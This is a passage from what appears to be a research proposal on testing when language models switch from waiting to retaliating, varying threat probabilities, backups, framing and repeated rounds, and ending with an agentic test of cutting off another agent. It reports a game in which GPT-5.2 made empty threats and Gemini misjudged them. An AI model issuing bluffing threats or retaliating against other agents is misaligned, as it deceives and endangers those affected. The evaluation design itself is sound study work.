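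Researchers would also have to measure the model's beliefs, because its choice could change as a result of a change in p. For example, a model might think that attackers avoid firms with backups. Yamin and colleagues found that small models' stated probabilities changed with the stakes, so researchers should ask for the probability both before and after revealing the losses. Even an accurate belief may not guide the choice. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, then predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat.

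Repeating the test with threat probabilities from 5% to 95% would show where each model switches from waiting to responding. With 100 runs per condition, a difference of 20 percentage points would usually be larger than chance alone would produce. Presenting the same problem as a military crisis, a business deal and a bare list of numbers would show how much the framing affects the models' choices.

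A second stage could let the other agent see the protection and respond to it over many rounds, with occasional accidental defections. The researchers could then measure whether backups make the protected model slower to retaliate and quicker to return to cooperation, and whether the other agent starts to exploit it.

A model could pass all of these tests and still fail in deployment, where nobody tells it how much a backup would limit the damage from a missed threat. To check for this, researchers could give an agent a working computer system, either with backups it can find for itself or with none, and record how much suspicious behaviour it tolerates before it cuts off another agent.
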